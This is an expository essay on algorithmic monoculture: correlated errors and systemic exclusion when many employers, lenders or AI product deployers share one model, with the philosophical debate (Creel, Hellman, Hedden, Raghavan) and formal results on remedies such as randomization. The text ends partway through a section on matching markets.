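# When many deployers share one model: correlated errors, repeated rejection, and shared refusals and halts

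## How many deployers come to share one model, and what they then have in common

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share a vendor, base model or training data. The standard example is employers who screen job applicants with one vendor's software, and a newer one is software companies that build their products on one language model. In a polyculture, decision-makers use different algorithms or their own judgment.

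Every method of screening people wrongly rejects some of them. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects still has a fair chance with another that screens differently, but one that runs the same software will probably repeat the mistake. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would by chance, and most of the worry about monoculture is about correlated errors.

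A model's provider is the company that makes it, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it in its own product or decisions. If a bank answers its customers with an OpenAI model, the bank is a deployer and OpenAI is the provider. Most of the research concerns deployers that accept or reject people, especially employers and lenders. But a language model can also decline a request (a refusal), and an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, can stop work it had begun (a halt). Deployers that share a model also have some of these refusals and halts in common.

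### From crops to credit scores

The term "monoculture" comes from farming. When a region plants a single variety of a crop, every plant has the same weakness, and one pathogen can destroy the whole harvest. Computer scientists borrowed the word for networks whose machines all run the same software, since an attacker who finds one flaw can use it to break into every machine. The Morris worm of 1988, an early self-spreading program, could infect only machines with particular versions of the Unix operating system, so the variety of systems on the network protected the other machines.

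Algorithmic monoculture usually means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, a definition from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They note that the analogy to monoculture in farming was already common in writing on computer security, and that the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale had extended it to lending, where methods of credit assessment had converged and then failed together once economic conditions changed. In all these cases, the damage occurs only after an outside shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed, in a model of two hiring firms, that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even without a shock.

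*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which assesses three objections to monoculture, warns against condemning it based on a quick comparison with agriculture. The comparison is misleading in at least one respect. A blight ruins the farmers who planted the crop, but a flaw in a shared screening model may do the deployers very little harm, because plenty of other applicants get through. The harm falls on the few people the model misjudges, on ordinary days as much as in a crisis.

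### Why deployers converge

A monoculture can arise without anyone planning it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each choose between their own human evaluators and a more accurate ranking of candidates from a single vendor. If the rival uses its own evaluators, a firm does better with the vendor's ranking. If the rival uses the vendor's ranking, a firm that also uses it will want the same candidates in the same order, but once the ranking is accurate enough, the gain in accuracy outweighs this drawback. So each firm buys the ranking, whatever the other does.

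Cost is another reason to share a model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, point out that sharing spreads the expense of a high-quality system over many users, and that an improvement reaches all of them at once. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, observe that few companies or public agencies have the technical capacity to build such systems, so many turn to the same suppliers. When they wrote, over a third of the Fortune 100 (the largest US companies by revenue) used one candidate screener, HireVue. By May 2023 the share was over 60%, according to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*.

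These reasons apply more strongly to large language models, since hardly any deployer could train a competitive one. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed financial firms and found that 63% run internal workflows on foundation models (general models that others adapt to their own purposes) from outside suppliers. OpenAI's models are used by 76% of firms, Google's by 57% and Anthropic's by 35%. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that outside suppliers accounted for a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022, and that the three leading model providers made up 44% of all the providers that firms named. The two surveys count different things, so the 44% and 76% figures do not show a trend.

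Concentration is even higher among AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all depend on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

Some evidence suggests that many deployers don't rely on a single model provider. The shares in the financial survey add up to well over 100%, so many firms must use several providers. A chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), an opinion article in Fortune, shows the share of enterprises running three or more model families rising from 68% to 81%. The direction is believable, but a chart in an opinion article is weak evidence. Nine of the 30 agents in the index let customers choose among providers.

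However, firms that each use several vendors do not necessarily create polyculture between firms. If every bank uses the same provider's model for customer complaints and a second provider's model for programming, each bank has two vendors, but all the banks still handle complaints with the same model. It matters which model handles a given kind of case at each place a person might take it, and none of these surveys measured that.

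### Ten deployers that each reject 5%

Suppose that 100,000 people each apply to the same ten deployers, and that every deployer rejects 5% of them. If the ten decide independently, the chance that all of them reject a given person is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use one model in the same way, anyone rejected by one is rejected by all, and the chance is 5%.

| | Ten separate decisions | One model, used in the same way |
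|---|---|---|
| Rejections that each deployer records | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People with at least one rejection | about 40,100 | 5,000 |
| People with three or more | about 1,150 | 5,000 |
| People with ten | none | 5,000 |

The number of rejections is the same in both columns, and only their distribution over people changes. With the shared model, about 35,000 fewer of the 100,000 applicants are rejected anywhere, but 5,000 are rejected everywhere. Rejection by every decision-maker a person approaches is called systemic rejection (Creel and Hellman call it systemic exclusion). *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the practical consequence in terms of the usual advice to try another place. In the example above, a second application cuts the risk of getting no acceptance from 5% to 0.25% when deployers decide separately, but leaves it at 5%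 when they share the model.

No deployer can detect any of this in its own records, which contain 100,000 applications and 5,000 rejections either way. An ordinary fairness audit of one deployer would not help much either. Creel and Hellman point out that an algorithm can satisfy any of the standard statistical tests of fairness between groups and still persistently misjudge the same individuals. Detecting the pattern requires following the same people from one deployer to the next. Bommasani and colleagues did this in 2026 with a hiring vendor's data and found more applicants rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

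The wider concept is outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same person or case gets the same outcome from every decision-maker. In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues gave it a measure, with failure at all *k* deployers as the outcome of interest:

H = (share of people who fail at all *k* deployers) ÷ (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

Here *f*₁ is the failure rate at deployer 1, and so on. The denominator is the rate of systemic rejection we would expect if each deployer kept its own rejection rate but decided independently. A value of 1 means that the observed rate matches this baseline, and a value above 1 means that failures fall on the same people more often than independence would predict. Dividing by the baseline makes it possible to detect a few people who fail with every model, even when the models are very accurate. Values from studies with different numbers of deployers are not comparable.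 With one shared model and a 5% rejection rate, the ratio is 20 for two deployers and about 512 billion for ten, although the same 5% of people are rejected in both cases.

The example leaves out two features of real decisions. The first is item difficulty. Some cases are hard or hopeless for everyone, so even separate decision-makers would agree a good deal. For example, a person who has not passed the bar exam will rightly be refused a post as a lawyer everywhere. The left-hand column therefore understates the agreement in any real polyculture. The second is a limit on places. The example assumes a threshold rule, under which a deployer accepts or refuses each case on that case's score and can accept as many as it likes, but hiring often has a fixed number of places. If two firms with one post each use the same ranking, the firm that chooses first takes the top candidate and the other has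 to take the next one, so their outcomes cannot be identical.

A language model's refusals follow a threshold rule, because answering one user does not take a place that another user needed. The arithmetic therefore applies to refusals unchanged. How close real products come to either column is an empirical question that evidence from hiring cannot settle.

### Degrees of sharing

Real deployers depart in several ways from the extreme case of "one model, used in the same way". The mildest departure is a different cut-off. Suppose that ten deployers buy the same score, and nine reject the bottom 5% while the tenth rejects only the bottom 1%. Only people in the bottom 1% are rejected everywhere, so the rate of systemic rejection drops from 5% to 1%. When the score is fully shared, the most lenient deployer's cut-off determines this rate. Deployers may also combine the vendor's score with their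 own information, and vendors may customise a system for each client, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper.

Deployers can also share a vendor without sharing a model. The vendor in the 2026 hiring study trains a separate model for each client but uses largely the same set of assessment games for all of them, and some of its models serve several employers. Different vendors can also use similar methods. The 2022 paper cites a description of the market for US college enrolment-management software, which has perhaps five to ten prominent vendors with markedly similar processes.

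For products built on language models, the sharing that matters most is a common base model, where two deployers each adapt the same foundation model. The 2022 paper tested whether this homogenizes outcomes, using one vision model and one language model. The results were mixed and depended a lot on how the base model was adapted. Linear probing, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on top of it, consistently gave more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning, which changes the base model's own parameters. Sharing only the training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous across three datasets used in fairness research, even though it seems a looser link, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups.

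So how closely two systems are related is a poor predictor of how often they will fail the same people. The experiments were also limited to classification benchmarks and used models far smaller than those in use now. Today's deployers, many of whom adapt a model with written instructions alone, plausibly resemble the linear-probing case more than the fine-tuning case, since they too leave the base model unchanged, but the 2022 experiments did not test this.

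The number of distinct models matters more than the number of deployers. If five of the ten deployers in the example use one model and five use another, and the two models err independently, the share of people rejected by all ten falls from 5% to 0.25%, or from 5,000 people to 250. Most of the protection comes from adding the second model, provided that its errors are independent of the first's. Two versions of one provider's model, or two providers' models trained on much the same data, may not err independently.

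### Where a refusal or a halt can arise

A screening model produces a score, and the deployer acts on it. A product built on a language model has more layers, and a refusal or a halt can come from any of them.

At the lowest level, deployers share the model's training. A provider trains its model to decline certain kinds of request, and it can train an agent to stop or ask for confirmation before certain kinds of step. Every product that uses that version of the model has these tendencies. Many providers also run filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and can block an answer or cut off an agent partway through a task. The filters are the same for all deployers who reach the model through the provider's own service, unless the provider gives some customers different settings. A deployer that runs an openly published model on its own machines gets the training without the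 provider's filters.

A third company, the agent builder, often sits between the model provider and the deployer. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page describes a chain of dependencies from model provider to agent builder to deployment, in which no single organisation bears clear responsibility. Staufer and colleagues found that consumer agents tend to come with built-in guardrails, while builder platforms such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally make them optional for the customer.

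The next level consists of the deployer's standing instructions, which tell the model what the product is for and what it should not discuss, and settings for which steps need a person's approval. Deployers differ most at this level, but they still have something in common. On HubSpot's agent builder, customers write no code and fill in the fields of a ready-made prompt template, an approach that Staufer and colleagues found across such platforms. Stopping an agent by hand also belongs to this level. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four have no documented way, although they run on their own, and on some business platforms the only options are to stop every agent or take the whole deployment down.

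Training and provider filters together make up the shared layer, the part of the decision that is the same for every deployer of the model. Its weight is easy to calculate if the deployers' own rules are independent of one another. Let the shared layer refuse a fraction *s* of requests, and let each deployer's own rules refuse a fraction *d* of what remains. The fraction that all ten products refuse is then

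*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*¹⁰

If ten products each refuse 5% of requests, 4% because of the shared layer and 1% because of the deployer's own rules, then about 4% of requests are refused by all ten, since the deployers' own refusals hardly ever coincide. Deployers can add refusals, but they can't lift one that comes from the shared layer unless the provider allows it. A user who goes from product to product can therefore get past a deployer's rules, but will keep being refused if the refusal comes from the shared layer.

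A provider can also withdraw the model altogether, by choice or under orders. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) quotes Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, on a case from the summer of 2026. He says the authorities ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and that the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. This is a customer's account, and Anthropic's may differ.

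Withdrawing a model is the most complete failure its deployers can share, because it stops every request, legitimate or not, and every agent in the middle of a task. It is also the only shared failure that nobody can miss. In a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, which ITPro also reports, 47% said their enterprise would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off service the next day. This is weak evidence, since the executives were guessing about a shutdown they had not experienced. Karstens's account suggests that the effect depends heavily on preparation. He says teams that had planned for any model to disappear overnight "barely noticed", while everyone else had to scramble.

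## The view that a shared model shuts the same people out

The best-known objection to monoculture is that the same people get rejected everywhere. The philosopher Kathleen Creel has developed this objection with several co-authors, starting with a 2022 article she wrote with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. Creel and Hellman think a firm can reject someone for a silly reason without wronging them, so they have to explain why the same reason becomes a moral problem once every firm uses it.

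### One firm's purple shoelaces

Creel and Hellman ask what rejected applicants could object to if a hiring manager interviewed only people who wear purple shoelaces. The rule's unpredictability alone doesn't wrong them, because nobody has a general right to predict an employer's choices. An applicant who relied on a published list of requirements may have a grievance, but it comes from the broken promise. If the applicants object that the decision made no sense, their objection depends on whose purposes the decision should have served. If employers had a duty to serve the public or the applicant, the wrong would lie in breaching that duty, whether or not the decision was arbitrary. That leaves the firm's own purposes, so on this reading a firm acts arbitrarily when it adopts a screening rule that, on good evidence, serves its own aims badly.

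Put that way, the complaint is odd, because it implies that the firm owes the applicant a duty to pursue its own profit more efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty. A single mistake is an even weaker basis for complaint, since every rule misjudges somebody and one error doesn't show that the firm had a better rule available.

Suppose Jane and Joe make widgets equally well and a firm's software picks only Jane. Creel and Hellman argue that Joe can't show unfairness by appealing to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. He and Jane are alike only relative to the aim of finding good widget makers, so his complaint is again that the tool serves the firm's aim badly. They still think an employer wrongs someone by rejecting her for her race, even where race predicts something the employer cares about. And in criminal justice, they think so much is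 at stake for the person that the decision-maker does have a duty to be accurate.

Readers who think employers owe every applicant serious consideration will not accept this, and the argument doesn't show that they must. They can still accept the second half of the article, which doesn't depend on it.

### The same rule at every firm

A machine learning model can pick up accidental patterns in its training data along with real ones. Creel and Hellman imagine a dataset in which the few people who went to Williams College all happened to be bad employees, so the model gives every Williams graduate a lower score. If one firm uses the model, a Williams graduate loses one opening, as she might because of one manager's personal theory, but if every firm uses it, she can't find work.

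The scale of exclusion matters because of what it does to the excluded person's life. Creel and Hellman note that it is objectionable under very different moral theories: Amartya Sen's because she can't develop her abilities, Joseph Raz's because she lacks real freedom, and John Rawls's because she may end up among the worst-off. Defending any of these theories would take a book, so they rest their central premise on wide agreement instead. The premise is safe for jobs and home loans but, as they accept, weaker for less important goods. How bad an exclusion is depends on how many places turn the person away and how important the good is.

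Arbitrariness is a smaller part of the problem here, because someone whom every lender rejects for a sound commercial reason is just as shut out as the Williams graduate. Those lenders can at least justify their rule by saying it makes them money, which they could not say of an arbitrary rule. Creel and Hellman compare this to discrimination law, where a practice that falls much harder on a minority needs a justification such as business necessity. They add that when the exclusion is close to total, profit may not be enough to justify it.

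Awkwardly for this view, no one in particular seems to do wrong. By the first half of the argument, each firm may use whatever rule it likes, and only the firms' combined choices cause the harm. So the remedy probably has to come from someone who can act on the whole market, such as a regulator or the vendor. Creel and Hellman's simplest proposal is that the state make it illegal for one company's algorithms to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending.

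The article is about jobs and loans, so applying its argument to refusals is an inference. If every product built on one model refuses to answer the same question, the person asking is in the Williams graduate's position. How serious the wrong is depends on how important the question is, so a refusal might matter if the question is about a drug overdose but hardly matters if the request is for a limerick.

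### What the people shut out could reasonably reject

In an unpublished manuscript, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, Creel later grounded the objection in contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan are not persuaded, but as they describe her argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject monoculture, provided that some feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce systemic exclusion without simply moving it to other people.

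Contractualism suits this purpose because it compares complaints person by person and does not add them up. Saving a million applicants a few dollars each doesn't outweigh one person's complaint that she can't find work. So for a contractualist, the fact that a good model shuts out very few people isn't enough to justify shutting them out.

The argument depends on the alternative as well as the principle. If the alternative to a shared model were ruinous, the firms and the other applicants could also reject it. If it only shut out different people, they would have the same complaint. The best-known reply to the argument is that, with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whatever software the firms use.

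Creel's answer depends on what she counts as a chance. She writes about software that screens résumés, and by a chance she means a score high enough to guarantee that a human will consider the application. Shortlists differ from jobs because one person can be on ten shortlists but can take only one job. Suppose ten firms each shortlist 100 of the same 1,000 applicants. If they share a ranking, people at all ten firms read the same 100 applications, and nobody reads the other 900. If each firm drew its 100 at random, only about 350 people would miss every shortlist. Nobody proposes a pure lottery, but the example shows that the firms could put several hundred more people on at least one shortlist without reading any more applications. The original 100 would go from ten shortlists to one on average, but their complaint looks weaker than that of people who are on no shortlist.

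Hedden and Raghavan object that a place on a shortlist is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, especially if she never learns she was shortlisted. They also reject Creel's idea of a chance, arguing that an applicant has a chance before the software screens her out, just as a team that misses the playoffs had a chance of the title when the season began. Their first objection is stronger, although they concede that an interview gives practice and perhaps confidence. But it assumes that the human reader doesn't affect who gets the job. If the software has misjudged an applicant and a reader would have noticed, making the shortlist can decide whether she gets the job. So Creel's argument is strongest where people check the software's verdicts and would sometimes overturn them.

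### Opportunity as a set of narrow places

Creel and Hellman did not defend their premise about opportunity. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), which Creel co-wrote, gives a fuller account. It builds on *Bottlenecks* (2014), in which the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin describes opportunity as a network of paths with bottlenecks in it. A bottleneck is a decision point that many paths run through, such as college admission.

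Fishkin judges a bottleneck by its severity and its legitimacy. Severity depends on how pervasive the bottleneck is (how many people and opportunities it affects) and how strict it is (whether failing it rules people out or only puts them at a disadvantage). Legitimacy is how well its effect on people's opportunities can be justified. The bar exam is very strict but not pervasive, because someone who fails it can still become an accountant. Software that rejects applicants outright for most of the large employers in a field is both strict and pervasive.

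A thought experiment from the philosopher Bernard Williams shows why a fair test is not enough. In his imaginary society, warriors receive all the wealth and esteem, and a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes one. The children of warriors win because they grow up better fed and better trained. If the society put every child in a warrior academy from birth, the contest would be fair, but a child with a gift for writing would still have no way to earn wealth or esteem. The same is true of a child who could have been a fine warrior but lacks the particular skills the contest measures, because there is no second contest.

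Jain and colleagues conclude that a severe bottleneck calls for action even if it is legitimate, and Creel and Hellman hold a similar view about profitable algorithms. The framework's weakness is that it sets no threshold for when a bottleneck is too severe. Fishkin's book treats severity as a qualitative judgment, which helps in deciding which bottleneck to loosen first, but a regulator setting a limit would need a number.

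They list five things that could vary: the components of the models, the criteria, the processes around the models, the decision-makers, and the people who actually get opportunities. Only the last has to vary, they argue. They imagine a society with a single algorithm that gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. This society has one decision-maker and one criterion, but it is pluralist in the sense that matters because nobody stays shut out. A hundred vendors whose models all favoured the same people would still leave others shut out. Bommasani and colleagues found a similar pattern in real hiring data, where some applicants failed everywhere even though different models from the vendor had evaluated them.

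Regulators should therefore look at outcomes across employers as well as the number of suppliers. If every firm's software rejects people with gaps in their résumés, someone who stopped work to look after a child will be rejected by all of them. No single employer's records would show this, so Jain and colleagues want the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to collect the data.

### Different models, or a draw among them

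To avoid rejecting the same people, firms could buy from different vendors or build models that look for different things. Creel and Hellman welcome this variety but doubt that it is enough, because rival vendors often train on the same data. For example, different models trained on ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million labelled photographs, share strange mistakes. They rely so heavily on backgrounds and textures that they mistake a squirrel leaning on a wet stone for a sea lion. Medical models have a similar problem, since their training data comes disproportionately from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

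The other remedy is to randomize, which Creel and Hellman explain with an example. A thousand people apply for a job and ten of them are well qualified. Of those ten, one model accepts everyone except Juan, and a second accepts everyone except Alice. Each model is right about 999 of the 1,000 applicants, so no firm has a reason to prefer one to the other. If every firm uses the first model, no firm will shortlist Juan. Creel and Hellman propose that firms keep both models and pick one at random for each decision, a method they take from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues.

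If ten firms all use the first model, Juan gets all ten wrongful rejections. If each firm instead tosses a coin to choose between the two models, Juan and Alice get about five each, and each has less than one chance in a thousand of being rejected by all ten. The total is still ten, so the firms lose nothing by randomizing. The total would rise if they included a slightly worse model. Creel and Hellman mention a third one that rejects both Bob and Carmelita, and if firms chose among all three with equal odds, the expected number of wrongful rejections would be about thirteen.

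The remedy works only if the draws are separate for each client and good models disagree about individuals. If a vendor made one draw for each applicant and sent the result to every client, Juan would be no better off, or would have swapped places with Alice. There is some evidence that good models do disagree, at least in lending. Creel and Hellman cite a finding by the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale that 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three US credit bureaus. Jain and colleagues see the draw as a fallback for markets with a single decision-maker, or where varied models still produce the same verdicts, and they would confine it to cases where the predictions are uncertain.

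### Lotteries and merit

The philosopher John Broome offers a reason to want a lottery for its own sake. In his 1991 paper *Fairness*, he argues that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of it. When their claims are unequal, he argues, each person's chance should be proportional to the strength of their claim. If two applicants' claims stand at 51 to 49, the second should have a 49% chance. Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson later relied on Broome's view to argue that institutions should randomize to some degree when they use machine learning to allocate scarce resources.

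Hedden and Raghavan reply that job applicants differ in merit, and that fairness may simply require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. They say that Broome offers no argument for the weighted lottery beyond finding it plausible. That is a little harsh, since he argues that it would be strange if two people with equal claims each had a 50% chance, and then a tiny drop in one person's claim took her chance to zero. Anyone who accepts a lottery between equal claims has to explain why fairness would require such a sudden drop. Still, this argument is strongest when the claims are nearly equal. When they are 90 to 10, a one-in-ten chance of hiring the much weaker candidate is harder to defend.

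They also reply that, even if Broome is right and fairness requires giving the stronger candidate a 90% chance and the weaker one 10%, a monoculture can come closer to this than a polyculture. A monoculture that always gives the job to the stronger candidate is off by ten percentage points, while a polyculture that amounts to a coin toss is off by forty. So it isn't enough to show that a polyculture gives people some chance, because the chances also have to be roughly right. Choosing at random among good models may achieve this fairly well, since someone whom nine out of ten good models accept gets a 90% chance, although agreement among models is an imperfect measure of merit.

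The merit objection has much less force against Creel and Hellman's own proposal, because Alice and Juan are both qualified and the shared model is wrong about Juan's merit. The objection also assumes that we can measure merit finely enough to rank people. Creel and Hellman doubt this for hiring, where there are many ways to be a good employee and the data capture only some of them. Jain and colleagues add that a record of achievement always reflects early opportunities as well as talent and effort. So a sensible position is to let merit decide where the models can detect a difference, and to draw lots where equally good models disagree.

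Broome's argument concerns scarce goods, so it doesn't carry over to a language model's refusals.

### How much independence one dataset can supply

Both remedies work only if firms can get accurate models that err on different people. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold study how far this is possible when all the models must be trained on one dataset. They consider the probability that all *k* firms' models misjudge a person whom a single model misjudges with probability *q*. With *q* = 10% and *k* = 5, it is 10% if the firms share one model and one in 100,000 if their models are trained on separate datasets. The researchers ask whether five models trained on one dataset can get near the lower figure.

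Using different models sometimes doesn't help, because the training data contain nothing about people like the applicant. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a qualified group that a model can only learn to recognise from an example. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group. All the models trained on that sample will then probably reject the group's members, however many firms and vendors there are. A model could avoid this only by accepting many people unlike anyone in its data, which would make it inaccurate. With 3,000 records the chance of missing the group falls to 5%, and with 7,000 to under 0.1%. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold prove that in the worst case, any learning method needs data that grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the risk of joint failure to γ.

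Dividing the data among the firms doesn't help such a group. If three firms each train on a third of the 3,000 records, the chance that all three miss the group is still 5%. If the group appears in only one firm's share, its members get one acceptance, when they might have had three if every firm had trained on all the records.

The calculation assumes that the records are a random sample of the population. If they are, collecting more data is an efficient way to reduce the risk, because the logarithm means that each tenfold cut requires the same additional amount. But a firm that keeps performance records only for people it hired could collect them for decades without learning anything about the people it always turns away.

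In other cases the data would support the right verdict, and the model misjudges someone because of chance in the training process, such as the random numbers it starts from (its seed). Then each firm can retrain on the same data with a fresh seed. The guarantee for this requires a stable method, one that, with the seed held fixed, gives the same verdict on a person from two different samples except with a small probability ρ. For all but a fraction √ρ of possible datasets, the probability that all *k* models fail is then at most

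(2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ

With *q* = 10%, ρ = 1% and five firms, this is about 0.24%. It holds for at least 90% of datasets, with no guarantee for the rest.

This is an improvement on 10%, but the limits are serious. The theorem applies only to people whom the method gets right more than half the time. That is most people, but those it usually misjudges are the most likely to fail everywhere. Stable methods also need so much data that Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold recommend collecting a separate sample for each model instead, unless a firm wants stability for other reasons. They also assume that every case has a fixed correct answer, which hiring often lacks.

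Creel's condition therefore seems to hold for people like Juan. Firms that already have several equally good models can choose among them at random at almost no cost. Random choice does not help people who are missing from everyone's data, and the alternative is to collect better records. Whether that counts as low-cost will depend heavily on the type of record, for example résumés or medical scans.

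A shared base model makes independence harder to achieve. Suppose each base model a provider trains has a one in ten chance of always misjudging a certain person, and otherwise never does. If five firms each built on a separately trained base, the chance that all five would misjudge the person is one in 100,000. If they all adapt the same base, the chance is one in ten, and adding more firms doesn't lower it. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold show more generally that sharing a base never lowers the risk of joint failure. Their results cover models that give yes-or-no verdicts, so applying them to language models is an inference, but most deployers of language models do build on a shared base.

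## The view that a shared model makes decisions worse overall

Creel's objection is about the people a shared model turns away. Kleinberg and Raghavan used a two-firm model to argue that sharing also makes decisions worse overall, so that firms end up with weaker staff even though each bought the shared model for its accuracy.

### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, each candidate has a value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm has one job to fill and chooses whether to use its own evaluator's ranking or the vendor's algorithm. The two evaluators make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. After both have chosen, the firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own.

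Suppose there are three candidates: Ann is worth 10, Ben 5 and Cat 0. One of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use is the Mallows model, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^(−*d*). Here *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and a larger φ means a more accurate ranking. Let φ be 2 for each firm's evaluator and 2.2 for the algorithm. The six possible rankings then have these probabilities:

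| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Own evaluator | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cat | 0 | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Ann, Cat, Ben | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Ann, Cat | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Cat, Ann | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Cat, Ann, Ben | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Cat, Ben, Ann | 3 | 4.8% | 3.9% |

The evaluator puts Ann first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. A firm that hires first therefore expects a candidate worth 7.14 with its evaluator and 7.39 with the algorithm. What the second firm can expect depends on both firms' methods:

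| Firm's method | Rival's method | If the firm hires first | If it hires second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own evaluator | Own evaluator | 7.14 | 5.27 | 6.21 |
| Algorithm | Own evaluator | 7.39 | 5.43 | 6.41 |
| Own evaluator | Algorithm | 7.14 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 7.39 | 5.00 | 6.19 |

The algorithm is the better choice for a firm whether the rival uses its own evaluator (6.41 against 6.21) or the algorithm (6.19 against 6.14). So both firms buy it and get 6.19 each, though they would have got 6.21 each if the algorithm did not exist. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer.

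We can check the totals using how often each candidate is hired. With separate evaluators, one of the firms hires Ann 88.4% of the time and Ben 71.4% of the time, for an average total value of 8.84 + 3.57 = 12.41. With the shared algorithm, the figures are 87.6% and 72.6%, for a total of 8.76 + 3.63 = 12.39. Adding the values of the first and second hires in the table gives the same totals.

The loss comes from the second hire. The second name on the shared list is worth 5.00 on average, no more than a candidate picked at random from the three. If the algorithm wrongly puts Ann last, both firms miss her, whereas a second evaluator would judge her independently. The total is highest, about 12.5, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own evaluator. But the firm with the evaluator would do better by switching to the algorithm, so this arrangement isn't stable.

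The loss in this example is only 0.2%, and a loss occurs only if the algorithm's φ is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator, so the two firms don't both use it. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough to leave both firms better off. The loss is largest at the bottom of the range, at about 0.8%.

### When the paradox holds

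Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions. The first, a preference for the first position, is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on the same list. Equivalently, the firm hiring second prefers a ranking of its own to an equally accurate one that its rival has already used. The second, a preference for weaker competition, is that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

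If both conditions hold, then however good the evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them both worse off. When the algorithm is only as accurate as the evaluators, the first condition means that a firm whose rival uses it prefers its own evaluator. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where that firm is indifferent between the two. There, the firm does as well sharing the algorithm as it does using its evaluator against a rival with the algorithm, which by the second condition is worse than when both firms used evaluators. If the algorithm is slightly better still, both firms strictly prefer to buy it, and both are still worse off than before. In the example this happens just above 2.14.

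Whether the conditions hold depends on the pattern of errors in the rankings. The Mallows model always meets them, but it ignores how far apart the candidates are in quality. If two candidates are adjacent in the true order, the model is as likely to swap them when one is far better as when they are nearly equal. The losses can then be arbitrarily large, and Kleinberg and Raghavan advise caution about this.

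A more realistic approach gives each candidate a score equal to their true value plus random noise. If the noise is normal (bell-curve) or Laplace, which has fatter tails, the conditions hold for any three candidates. With 15 candidates and Laplace noise, the first condition can fail, and a firm may then do better with the same ranking as its rival than with an equally accurate one of its own. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking by drawing one name at a time, with better candidates more likely to come up. In this model, the next name on a list the rival has already picked from is exactly as good on average as the top name on a fresh list of the remaining candidates, so a firm does best with the most accurate ranking, whatever its rival does.

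The second condition can also fail, as Kleinberg and Raghavan show with three candidates worth 3, 2 and 0. Under an unusual pattern of noise, a more accurate rival takes the middle candidate more often, and the worst one less often, than a less accurate rival would. The second firm then more often has an easy choice between the candidates worth 3 and 0, so it gains from a stronger rival.

The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan report are small. With three candidates, normal noise and values spread evenly around zero, the total is about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average hire is worth 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. Larger losses are possible if a bad hire costs the firm more than they produce, and Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct cases in which the total is positive under the best arrangement but negative under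 the shared algorithm. Their theorem shows that an algorithm's accuracy for each firm doesn't guarantee accuracy across all of them, but it gives little reason to expect a large loss when two firms share one.

The mechanism also doesn't carry over to refusals, because it depends on a fixed number of places. The second firm does worse only because the first has already taken someone.

### Many firms and one cutoff

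*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that the advantage of separate judgments can be much larger when there are many firms. In its model there are more applicants than jobs, all firms have the same number of places, and each applicant ranks the firms in a random order. Each applicant has a true value *v*, but firms see only a score equal to *v* plus noise. In a monoculture, each applicant has one noise value, so every firm sees the same score. In a polyculture, each firm draws its own noise from the same distribution, so all firms are equally accurate.

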